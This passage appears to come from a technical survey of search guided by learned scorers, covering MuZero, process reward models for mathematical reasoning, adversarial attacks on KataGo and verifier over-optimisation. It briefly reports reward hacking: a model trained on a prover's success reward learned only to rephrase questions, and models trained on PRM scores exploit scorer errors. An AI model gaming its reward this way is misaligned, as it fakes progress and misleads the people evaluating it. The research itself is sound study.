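In Hamrick and colleagues' main comparison, search at test time raised the median from 90.3 to 100 per cent. In a separate evaluation of finished agents, which left out Go, the gain was 7.4 points, and the agents performed slightly worse with 625 simulations than with the usual number. He and colleagues, by contrast, found that MuZero played substantially better with search than with its prior alone, in all three environments and throughout training.

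Timing explains part of the difference, because Hamrick and colleagues scored their agents at the end of long training runs, when the prior had already learned most of what it could from search. Jinke He and colleagues suggest that the prior may have become nearly optimal in many of those tasks, which would leave search little to improve. Earlier in training, search chooses better actions than the prior, and the prior learns from them. The choice of tasks also matters, since a median over eight tasks hides the large gains in Go and Acrobot.

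He and colleagues' more pessimistic findings come from the experiment without the critic, where search guided by the learned prior improved on the prior alone by a limited amount in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and not at all in Breakout. Since full MuZero did gain from search in Breakout, the critic's leaf values probably supplied much of the benefit. However, random play is a crude substitute for a critic, so the experiment may understate how useful the model is. Hamrick and colleagues' experiment with the true simulator is consistent with this pattern, since a perfect model raised the median by only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed when the ghosts would become dangerous again, which the screen doesn't show.

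He et al. speculate that the model helps mainly by improving the value and policy functions. Training the network to predict several steps ahead would give it a richer internal description of the situation, and simulating the future when choosing an action would matter less. The policy's strong results without search fit this view, but the results in Go don't, because longer searches there keep improving play.

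### Correcting the loss when outcomes are uncertain

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it returns one next state for each action. Many real problems involve chance, and later versions of MuZero add random outcomes to the model. *λ-models* (2023) argues that adding them biases the training loss. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens and proposes a correction.

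The two rooms worth 6 and 12 show the problem. Training compares the value of a state sampled from the model with the value of the state that occurred, and squares the difference. A perfect model samples each room half the time, independently of which room occurred. Half the time the rooms match and the squared error is 0; otherwise it is 36, so the average is 18. A model that always predicts a state worth 8 has an average error of (4 + 16) / 2 = 10. The loss is lower for this model than for the perfect one, even though the true expected value is 9.

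The excess comes from the variance of the model's own predictions, which is 9 for the perfect model and 0 for the wrong one. Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance from several samples of the model and subtract it. The perfect model then scores 9, and the wrong one still scores 10.

This correction doesn't solve a related problem with the critic. Even if the random model is perfect, the loss will often compare the predicted value of the red room with a result from the blue room, because both follow from the same action. This pulls both estimates towards 9 and removes the difference that a planner needs. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss only for the model, and training the critic by ordinary temporal-difference learning on real states.

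A deterministic model can provably support correct one-step value estimates in a random environment, which justifies MuZero's original design. The invented state worth 9 is an example. In the accompanying experiments, models that represent randomness still performed better in some environments.

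## Language-model search guided by process reward models

Unlike MuZero, a language model that solves a mathematics problem in writing needs no learned world model, because the new state is simply the existing text plus the step it has just written. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey systems that search over such text. They describe the setting as planning with deterministic transitions, since each step leads to exactly one next state.

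Each of AlphaZero's four parts has a counterpart here. The language model is the policy prior. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations of the text so far, and sampling from these gives candidate steps, often a line or a few sentences each. The growing text is the state, and the world model only has to append the new step. A verifier, which is any scorer of full or partial answers, replaces the critic. A search procedure selects which texts to extend and which one to return.

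A chess position has about thirty legal moves, so a program can score them all, but the number of possible next sentences in a text is practically unlimited. The search therefore considers only the steps that the language model samples, and even a perfect verifier can't choose a step the model never samples.

The rules of chess determine who has won, but nothing in a language model's finished solution establishes whether the answer is right. Researchers have reference answers for training problems, but not for the new problems the system must solve. A search over mathematical text therefore ends with a prediction, as MuZero's does. Programming is a partial exception because the search can run the code against tests. Wei and colleagues find that tree search works best where such reliable checks exist. They report that studies in mathematics and programming routinely show gains of 10 to 40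 per cent over greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single solution by always choosing the most probable next token.

### Best-of-N, beam search and tree search

Best-of-N is the simplest procedure. The language model writes N complete solutions independently, the verifier scores each one, and the program returns the solution with the highest score. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is

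1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.1 and N = 16, the chance that at least one solution is right is about 81 per cent. The system reaches this ceiling only if the verifier picks out a right solution whenever there is one. Researchers usually compare the result with majority voting, which needs no verifier and returns the most common final answer. Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

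A verifier used this way scores only finished solutions, so it needs no foresight. The system's choice of a first step still depends on how the whole solution turned out. This foresight comes from the search, which writes each solution to the end and uses as much computation on solutions that start badly as on promising ones.

Beam search saves some of that computation by dropping weak solutions early. The program samples several first steps, scores them and keeps the best B. It then samples C next steps from each of these, which gives B × C longer texts, and again keeps only the best B. With B = 4 and C = 3, it scores 12 texts in each round and discards 8. This continues until the solutions are complete. The program never returns to a discarded text, so it can't undo an early misjudgement. The verifier also has to score unfinished solutions, so the meaning of its score matters much more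 than in best-of-N.

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a partial solution that it set aside earlier. It works much as in AlphaZero, but the value of a new step may come from a verifier or from completing the solution and checking it. According to Wei and colleagues, searches in mathematics typically use 16 to 128 simulations and reach depths of 8 to 20 steps. Each simulation takes more compute than one in AlphaZero because the language model must generate new text.

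Designers also vary what the tree contains and how values travel through it. For code, many systems pass up the highest value instead of the average, because one working program is enough. In some systems, each node is a complete solution and each branch is an attempt to rewrite it. In a system called RAP, the language model also predicts the next state and its reward, so it serves as policy, world model and critic at once. (Some newer reasoning models explore alternatives within one long output and need no external tree.)

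### Scoring whether a step is correct

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) compared two kinds of learned verifier: outcome reward models, which learn from the final result of each solution, and process reward models (PRMs), which learn from a label for each step.

To train the PRM, human labellers judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The team mostly chose solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since these had to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. Labellers stopped at the first wrong step. The trained PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. This score is slightly biased against long solutions, since ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82 and twenty give 0.67.

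The system solved 78.2 per cent of 500 problems held out from training when this PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem. The outcome model did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM did much better than both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. In one hand-picked example, the language model solved a trigonometry problem in only 0.1 per cent of its attempts, so about two of the 1,860 solutions were right, and the PRM ranked a right one first.

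The two verifiers were trained on different data, with far more solutions for the outcome model, so the team also ran a controlled comparison. They trained small verifiers on identical solutions, which the large PRM labelled in place of humans. Verifiers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Those trained on labels based on the final answer did worst, partly because solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning are still labelled as good.

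A correctness score covers only what the model has already written. That is enough for a finished solution, because if every step is correct, so is the answer. But it doesn't show whether an unfinished solution is getting closer to one. Lightman and colleagues ran into this problem while collecting labels. Their instructions distinguished "positive" steps, which are correct and make progress towards the solution, from "neutral" ones, which are acceptable but don't. In an early phase of the project, labellers extended solutions one step at a time, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps.

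The final scoring method counted neutral steps as positive. Counting them as negative would have made little difference, giving a result of 77.4 per cent. This is unsurprising in best-of-N, where a solution that made no progress would not reach the right answer. In a beam search, a verifier that scores only correctness would add no foresight, so any foresight in the choice of steps would have to come from the language model that proposes them.

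### Scoring the chance of a right final answer

A verifier can instead estimate the probability that the final answer will be right, given the text so far. This is a value function in the ordinary sense, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and no discounting.

The Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, illustrates the difference. With the numbers 1, 1, 3 and 8, the step 3 + 8 = 11 is correct arithmetic, but no combination of 1, 1 and 11 makes 24. The step 3 × 8 = 24 is also correct, and multiplying by 1 twice finishes the puzzle. A correctness score can't distinguish these two steps, while a good value estimate would be near 0 for the first and near 1 for the second.

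Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, prove that a verifier learns such values from final results alone. The method is to give every partial solution the label of the complete solution it came from, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and to train the verifier to minimise the squared error. Suppose ten training solutions begin with the same two steps and seven of them end correctly. The verifier has to give that beginning a single score v, and the total squared error is

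7(v − 1)² + 3v²

The slope of this expression is 14(v − 1) + 6v, which is zero at v = 0.7, so the best score is the share of solutions that ended correctly. AlphaZero's critic learns in the same way when every position in a game is labeled with the final result.

The same network can evaluate a finished answer or predict a future one, depending on where in the solution its output is read. Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome model to predict the final result after every token (a word or piece of a word), but used only its last score, which evaluates an answer already written. A score read halfway through would be a prediction about an answer the solution hasn't reached yet.

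Yu and colleagues used their value model to guide beam search with a 7-billion-parameter language model. In the Game of 24, greedy decoding solved 11 per cent of the puzzles, majority voting over 100 attempts solved 11.7 per cent, and beam search with 20 candidates per step solved 78.7 per cent. Like the replacement tests on MuZero, this comparison kept part of the system fixed. All three methods used the same language model, so the improvement came from the value model and the search together.

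In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) estimate the chance of success more directly. They have a second language model, the completer, finish a partial solution several times (eight in their main experiments), and a program checks each ending against the known answer. The "soft" label is the share of endings that are right. The "hard" label is 1 if any ending is right and 0 otherwise. The team then trains a PRM to predict these labels, so that during use it can score a step without generating any endings.

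The hard and soft labels measure different things. If each ending is right with probability q, the expected hard label for N endings is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. With eight endings, a step from which the completer succeeds 40 per cent of the time almost always gets a hard label of 1. Even at 10 per cent, the label is 1 more than half the time. A mistaken step can therefore be labelled good because the completer recovered from it once. When Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand, the hard labels agreed with theirs 86 per cent of the time with four endings and, as expected, less often with more. Verifiers trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well, and the team mostly used hard labels because they were simpler to train on.

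The PRM reached 44.5 per cent on the same 500 MATH problems when choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 40.4 per cent for an outcome model and 39.4 per cent for majority voting. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems that need fewer steps, the PRM's lead over the outcome model was only 1.4 points. A weak verifier can also make results worse. When a small PRM scored solutions from a much larger language model, the system did worse than majority voting, and with the smallest models, adding more candidates lowered accuracy.

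Step scores can catch an error that an outcome score misses. In one exam question, the first term of an arithmetic sequence is 18, and the sum of the first six terms equals the sum of the first seven. One solution gave the six-term sum as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d, where d is the difference between consecutive terms. The PRM's score fell from 0.99 to 0.53 at that step and later to 0.38. The outcome model scored this wrong solution 0.84 and a correct one 0.73.

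### Success depends on who finishes the solution

A step's chance of success depends on which model completes the solution. Suppose a small model can finish a difficult proof from a given step 10 per cent of the time, and a larger model 80 per cent of the time. A verifier trained on the small model's completions would score the step near 0.1 and steer the search towards something easier, even though the step is sound.

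The textbook result about choosing one step at a time requires the optimal value function, but the verifiers above estimate success if an existing language model continues from each step. If these estimates were exact, choosing steps by them would improve on that model alone but could still miss the best plan, much as planning with MuZero's model can rule out a policy that its agent has never followed.

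The search widens the gap. The value estimates give the chance of success if one model writes the rest of the solution without help, but the beam search keeps sampling and selecting at every later step. The system's real chance of success from a given text is therefore usually higher than the estimate, and the difference may vary between texts.

### The same steps under different scores

Suppose a language model is partway through a problem and has a 40 per cent chance of solving it from there. It proposes two next steps. Step A restates the problem. Step B makes a substitution that simplifies the equation, but its algebra could be wrong.

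| | Step A: restatement | Step B: substitution | Step chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the step is correct | 0.99 | 0.90 | A |
| Chance of a right answer after the step | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |
| Change in that chance | 0.00 | +0.30 | B |

The value of 0.70 already includes the risk of an algebra mistake. A correctness score reflects that risk but not the benefit. In a search that multiplies correctness scores, the model could restate the problem ten times and still score 0.904, higher than the 0.90 for a single substitution.

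In this example, ranking the steps by chance of success or by the change in that chance leads to the same choice. This always happens when two steps continue the same text and one model supplies both numbers, because calculating the change subtracts the same starting chance, here 0.40, from each. A beam search also has to compare steps that continue different texts, where the two rankings can lead to different choices. Suppose step C lowers one text's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and step D raises another's from 0.30 to 0.50. If the beam has room for only one, ranking by chance of success keeps C (0.55 against 0.50), even though C made its text worse, while ranking by the change keeps D (+0.20 against −0.05).

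If the language model had to finish both texts without further help, C would be more likely to succeed. D could be the better choice only if the search continues. A beam that always keeps the texts with the highest chances of success can fill up with continuations of one text that did well early, including poor continuations, and drop every alternative before its merits become clear.

### Rewarding progress, as measured by another model

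Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that process rewards should measure the change. Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the advantage of an action:

A = (chance of success after the step) − (chance of success before it)

Setlur and colleagues don't use the advantage alone. Their beam search ranks each partial solution by

Q + αA

where Q is the chance that the language model being searched, the base model, will succeed after the step, and α sets the weight of the advantage. If C and D keep the numbers above, C scores 0.55 − 0.05α and D scores 0.50 + 0.20α. The search prefers D once α exceeds 0.2. When the solutions are complete, an estimate of success alone decides which one the system returns.

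A comes from a different solver, which the team calls the prover. The base model is often a poor prover because, on a hard problem, it fails from nearly any point in the solution, so hardly any step changes its chances of success. A very strong prover's chances also barely change, because it succeeds from nearly any point, even after a useless or mistaken step.

A good compromise is a prover that gets several attempts. If the base model succeeds from some text with probability q, and an ideal verifier picks the best of K attempts, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Take two steps after which the base model has a 10 per cent and a 30 per cent chance:

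| Attempts allowed to the prover | Chance after the weaker step | Chance after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The gap between the two steps' chances of at least one success is about twice as large with four attempts as with one, but it almost disappears with 32. The best number of attempts depends on how hard the problem is. If the chances of success on a single attempt were 1 and 3 per cent, the chances of at least one success in 32 attempts would be about 28 and 62 per cent, a much larger gap than four attempts would produce.

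Setlur and colleagues also analysed which provers help when the base model learns from these scores. The guaranteed improvement grows with how much the prover's advantages vary across the steps that the base model proposes. It shrinks if the steps that are good under the prover are very different from those that are good under the base model. Neither condition requires the prover to solve problems better than the base model, so a weaker prover can in principle improve a stronger base model.

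The team tested the method on MATH with three Gemma 2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). They trained verifiers to predict the advantage, so the prover doesn't have to run during the search. According to the paper's summary, the beam search was over 8 per cent more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient than using an outcome model to choose among complete solutions. The detailed results give larger savings, 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest, so the lower range is safer to rely on. Part of the gain comes from searching step by step instead of ranking finished solutions. A comparison with a beam search that used only the chance of success isolates the effect of the advantage better, and there the new score needed about one-eighth of the compute.

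The choice of prover mattered roughly as the analysis predicts. For the smallest model, provers with 4 attempts worked better than those with 2 or 32. When the team used the Gemma models as provers, the 9-billion-parameter model worked best for the smallest model and the 27-billion-parameter model for the middle one. But for the largest model, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the largest model itself.

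In a related experiment, the team trained a language model by reinforcement learning, using a strong prover's chance of success as the reward. The model learned to produce only rephrasings of the question and never solved it. Rephrasings earned a high reward because the prover could solve the problem after them. Their advantage, meaning the change in the prover's chance of success, would have been about zero, since the prover could solve the problem just as well before. The failed scorer did look ahead, but it predicted the prover's success rather than that of the model writing the solution.

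### Verifiers that reason before they score

The verifiers above read a partial solution and output a number directly. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that earlier PRMs of this type usually failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to critique each step.

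*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches. Its verifier, ThinkPRM, is a reasoning model that writes out a check of each step before marking it correct or incorrect. Prompting alone wasn't reliable enough, because changing a few words of the instructions could shift the results by 3 to 4 points, and the models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The team therefore collected 1,000 written checks whose verdicts matched the human labels from Lightman and colleagues, and trained the models on them.

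The 1,000 checks contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1 per cent of the human data set. ThinkPRM did better than direct scorers trained on the full human data set, by up to 8 points on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. It also did better in best-of-N and beam search. It did better on science questions and programming too, although its training checks covered only mathematics.

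With such a verifier, the critic computes its score at the moment of choice instead of doing a single lookup, and it can use more computation by writing a longer check or several independent ones. But ThinkPRM learned from labels of correctness, so it reviews existing steps rather than looking ahead. Even after long and careful reasoning, it could still score the restatement in step A above the substitution in step B. Some of the untrained models started solving the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, which comes closer to looking ahead. Khalifa and colleagues treat this as a fault because it often produced no usable verdict.

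*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained PRMs without human labels or known answers, both of which are scarce. A language model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. The resulting PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks and 66.4 for one whose labels came from a checker given the correct answer.

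Rahman and colleagues explain that knowing the answer helped less than it might have because it biased the checker, which tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound ones when it was wrong. The score was supposed to measure the correctness of each step, but it also reflected the outcome. When the team labelled 788 steps without seeing the automatic labels, they agreed with the majority vote on 89 per cent of them and with single checks on 76 per cent.

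They then used their PRMs as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter language model. With a PRM that explains its verdicts, the model averaged 47.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent when the reward came from checking final answers. With a PRM that gives verdicts alone, it averaged only 44.1 per cent, even though that PRM had scored slightly higher on ProcessBench. A verifier's skill at finding the first wrong step therefore only imperfectly predicts how useful it is as a reward. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that language models trained directly on PRM scores can learn to exploit a PRM's errors instead of reasoning better.

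Correctness labels suit mathematics, where a step is usually either valid or not. They are harder to apply to agents (language models that carry out tasks by using software), because opening a file or sending a query is rarely right or wrong in itself. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that verifiers for such tasks must estimate an action's quality from its eventual outcomes. A verifier trained this way is a value function, so as search moves from written proofs to actions, more of the system's foresight is likely to come from the verifier.

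## What happens when search meets a scorer's mistakes

A system that relies on a learned scorer for foresight inherits the scorer's mistakes. Search can correct a mistake by looking past the point where the scorer goes wrong. It can also make the problem worse, because comparing many options and picking those with high scores favors the ones the scorer overrates. In Go, trained opponents steer superhuman programs into positions that the programs misjudge, and extra search makes the programs somewhat less vulnerable. In mathematics, the system's own search selects for the verifier's errors even without an opponent.

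### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains by self-play and chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, much as AlphaZero does. Even without search, its network can compete with top professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

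The adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. Its tree search used KataGo's network to model KataGo's replies, so it could plan for the moves KataGo was likely to make. The team could run that network on any position but could not read its parameters.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 of these games, the critic always estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after KataGo's last move. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo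 from passing too early, and this adversary lost every game.

The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired version of KataGo, and it found a weakness that has been much harder to remove. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary sets up a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo's critic typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often changes its estimate only one move before the capture.

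This cyclic adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. But a Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games, and then won 14 of 15 games without software against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on a popular Go server. The expert even won after giving the program nine free moves at the start. The weakness extends beyond KataGo. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

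### How far more search helps

KataGo measures its search budget in visits, which correspond to AlphaZero's simulations. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 128 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the cyclic adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

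KataGo's results improve slowly as it searches more. With 10 million visits, it needs over an hour per move on a powerful home computer and still loses most of its games against the adversary. The table may even overstate how much search improves KataGo's judgement. The adversary's search assumes that KataGo plays its network's moves without searching, and this assumption becomes less accurate as KataGo's search budget grows. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more.

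To rule out these explanations, the team's expert picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. Each was the last position from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with its original 1,600 visits. It ranked a winning move first in two of the positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000, which is about 300 times the original number. So search does correct the critic in most of these positions when given enough visits.

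But the final adversary had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, and it set its traps further ahead. When KataGo had 10 million visits, its last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves when the earlier adversary played the weaker KataGo. The team also gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

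Two extra moves matter so much because the critic's estimate changes only in positions where the ring is about to be captured. A search that stops before then gets the same wrong estimate from every leaf, so averaging doesn't help. If each move in the critical line gets a tenth of the visits of the position before it, one visit in a million reaches the end of a six-move line, and one in 100 million reaches the end of an eight-move line. Real searches shift their visits as results come in, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how many more visits a longer line needs.

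### Defences, and the attacks that followed

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. The first two protected well against known attacks, but all three failed against adversaries trained to beat them.

The first defence was to train on the positions that cause the trouble. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 search visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it began to win again with a slightly different ring of stones. Tseng's team continued to find new attacks as the developers added more positions.

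| Program under attack | Type of attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
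| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer-based program | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the organisation behind the research. The rows involve different attackers with different amounts of training, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The rise from 27 to 56 per cent, for instance, doesn't mean that KataGo became weaker between December and May.

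The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but it can't because Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position. A group that the adversary had lost then comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves as illegal. The trap plays out within a few moves, so a larger search finds it more easily than it finds a cyclic attack.

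For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. With 16 or more visits, each new KataGo usually beat every adversary it had met. The final adversary still won 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter as much compute as the defence. A new attacker, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent at 512 visits with less than 5 per cent of the defence's compute. Its win rate fell to 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence did increase the compute needed to attack a larger search.

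The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. In a transformer, any point can exchange information with any other in a single layer. Tseng's team trained a transformer-based program that reached the level of top human players, but it lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained version of the original adversary, so they suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself may seldom explore such positions, so its critic learns little about them.

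A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers looks better, though on a narrower test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this design on 24 games by the original adversary. The estimated probability of a successful attack was 23.9 per cent, against 70.4 per cent for a purely convolutional network. But KataGo's first defence also worked against the original adversary, so this result is weak evidence of how the design would fare against a new one. KataGo has since moved to transformers as well. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Such gains in ordinary play don't establish that the cyclic weakness is gone, given how Tseng's transformer fared.

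Tseng and colleagues still think a complete defence may be possible, because training a program to resist any fixed attack takes little compute. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. If finding varied attacks took less compute, a program could train on many more of them. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, which might reveal cyclic attacks without anyone pointing them out.

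### Why the winner's score is too high

The Go adversary needed a lot of training to find positions that KataGo's critic overrates. A search that compares many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one finds overrated candidates without an opponent, because a high score can reflect either a good candidate or a large overestimate.

Suppose the true worth of the candidates follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer adds an independent error with the same average and spread to each candidate's worth. Since worth and error vary equally, each contributes half of the highest-scoring candidate's score on average.

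| Candidates compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The winner's score overstates its true worth by 1.09 with 10 candidates and by 2.29 with 1,000. Even a scorer that is right on average therefore overrates the candidate it selects. Comparing more candidates still helps in this example, because the winner's true worth also rises.

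That stops being the case if a few errors are very large. Suppose each solution that a language model writes is right with a probability of 10 per cent. Another 1 per cent are traps, wrong solutions that the verifier scores above everything else, and it ranks all other solutions correctly. The system then returns a right answer only if its N candidates include a right one and no trap, which has a probability of

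0.99ᴺ − 0.89ᴺ

The first term is the chance that there is no trap. The second removes the cases in which every candidate is an ordinary wrong solution. The system's success rate is 10 per cent with one candidate and 59 per cent with 10, and it peaks at about 72 per cent with 23. It then falls to 37 per cent with 100 candidates and almost zero with 1,000. Traps remain the same small share of the candidates, but a larger search is more likely to find one. MuZero's breadth-first search probably failed for a related reason, by choosing actions that its critic overrated.

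Gao, Schulman and Hilton began the systematic study of this effect, called over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models' scores. The large model's score typically rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

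How long a scorer's mistake does damage depends on whether the score is used only in search or also in training. Wei and colleagues point out that a reward used in search affects only the current problem, whereas reinforcement learning uses it to change the model's parameters. An overrated solution therefore spoils one answer if only the search uses the score, but it can affect later answers too if engineers train the model on what the search found, as they do with many of the systems in the survey.

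### When repeated sampling overtakes search

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) measures how an imperfect verifier affects beam search as the search grows. The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH. The verifiers were a value model trained on final results and a process reward model (PRM) trained on the Math-Shepherd labels.

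They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the language model writes complete solutions independently, without guidance from a verifier. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. Both methods finished the same number of solutions, from 1 to 32.

With both models, both verifiers and both sets of problems, search started well ahead of repeated sampling but fell behind as the number of solutions grew. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 percentage points with one solution, had no lead left with 16 solutions, and trailed by about 5 points with 32. Search guided by the value model trailed by about 10 points with 32 solutions. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model with only four solutions.

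The next table gives search's lead in coverage over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. For each of the last two rows, the team left the row's difficulty level out of the training data.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
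| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

For the value model, the loss with 32 solutions grows at every level, and further on unfamiliar problems. The PRM does worse almost everywhere, but this is weak evidence against PRMs in general, because Yu and colleagues found that the Math-Shepherd data were noisy and lacked some labels. The PRM's deficit with 32 solutions was already large, and leaving a level out of the training data added only about 1 to 2 points to it.

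The comparison, if anything, favored search. For every solution it kept, the beam search wrote eight candidates at each step, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling for the same number of finished solutions. It therefore needed more text to gain its early lead, and it later fell behind despite generating more.

### How a beam loses the right answer

Yu and colleagues examined why searches failed when they generated 64 candidates at each step and kept the 8 that a value model ranked highest. They called a partial solution valid if the language model could still reach the right answer from it, which they tested by having the model finish it 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failed searches, the language model generated valid candidates at some step, but the value model ranked all of them too low to be kept. In the rest, the language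 model generated no valid candidates at some step.

A beam search never backtracks, so it fails if a single selection discards every valid candidate. Suppose each selection has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a valid candidate, independently of the others. The chance that one survives is 60 per cent after 10 steps and 21 per cent after 30. Repeated sampling runs every attempt to the end, so although most attempts fail, the verifier can't discard a successful one partway through.

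However, a candidate counts as "valid" if even one of its continuations ends correctly, which is as lenient as the hard labels in Math-Shepherd. Some of the discarded candidates were therefore unlikely to lead to a right answer, and losing them did less harm than one would expect from the failure counts.

When the team kept 8 candidates per step but generated more to choose from, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. In a separate test of the first step alone, the share of problems with at least one valid candidate kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 256, but the share in which the verifier kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell, much as in the example with traps. Selection failed most often where valid candidates were rare, which is also where search should help most.

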